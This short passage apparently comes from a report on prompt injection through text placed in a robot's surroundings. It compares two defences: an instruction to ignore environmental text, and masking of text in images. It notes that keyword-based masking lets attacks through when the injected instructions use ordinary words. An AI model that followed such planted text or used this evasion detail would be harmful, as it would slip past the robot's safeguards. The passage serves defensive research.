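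The two kinds of defence tested both reduced the attack's success. One told the model to ignore text in its surroundings, and the other used software to find text in the picture and cover it before the model processes the picture. Covering all text worked best, but a robot that has to find a shop or a room needs to read the signs. Covering only text with suspicious keywords let many of the attacks through, because the instructions can use ordinary words.
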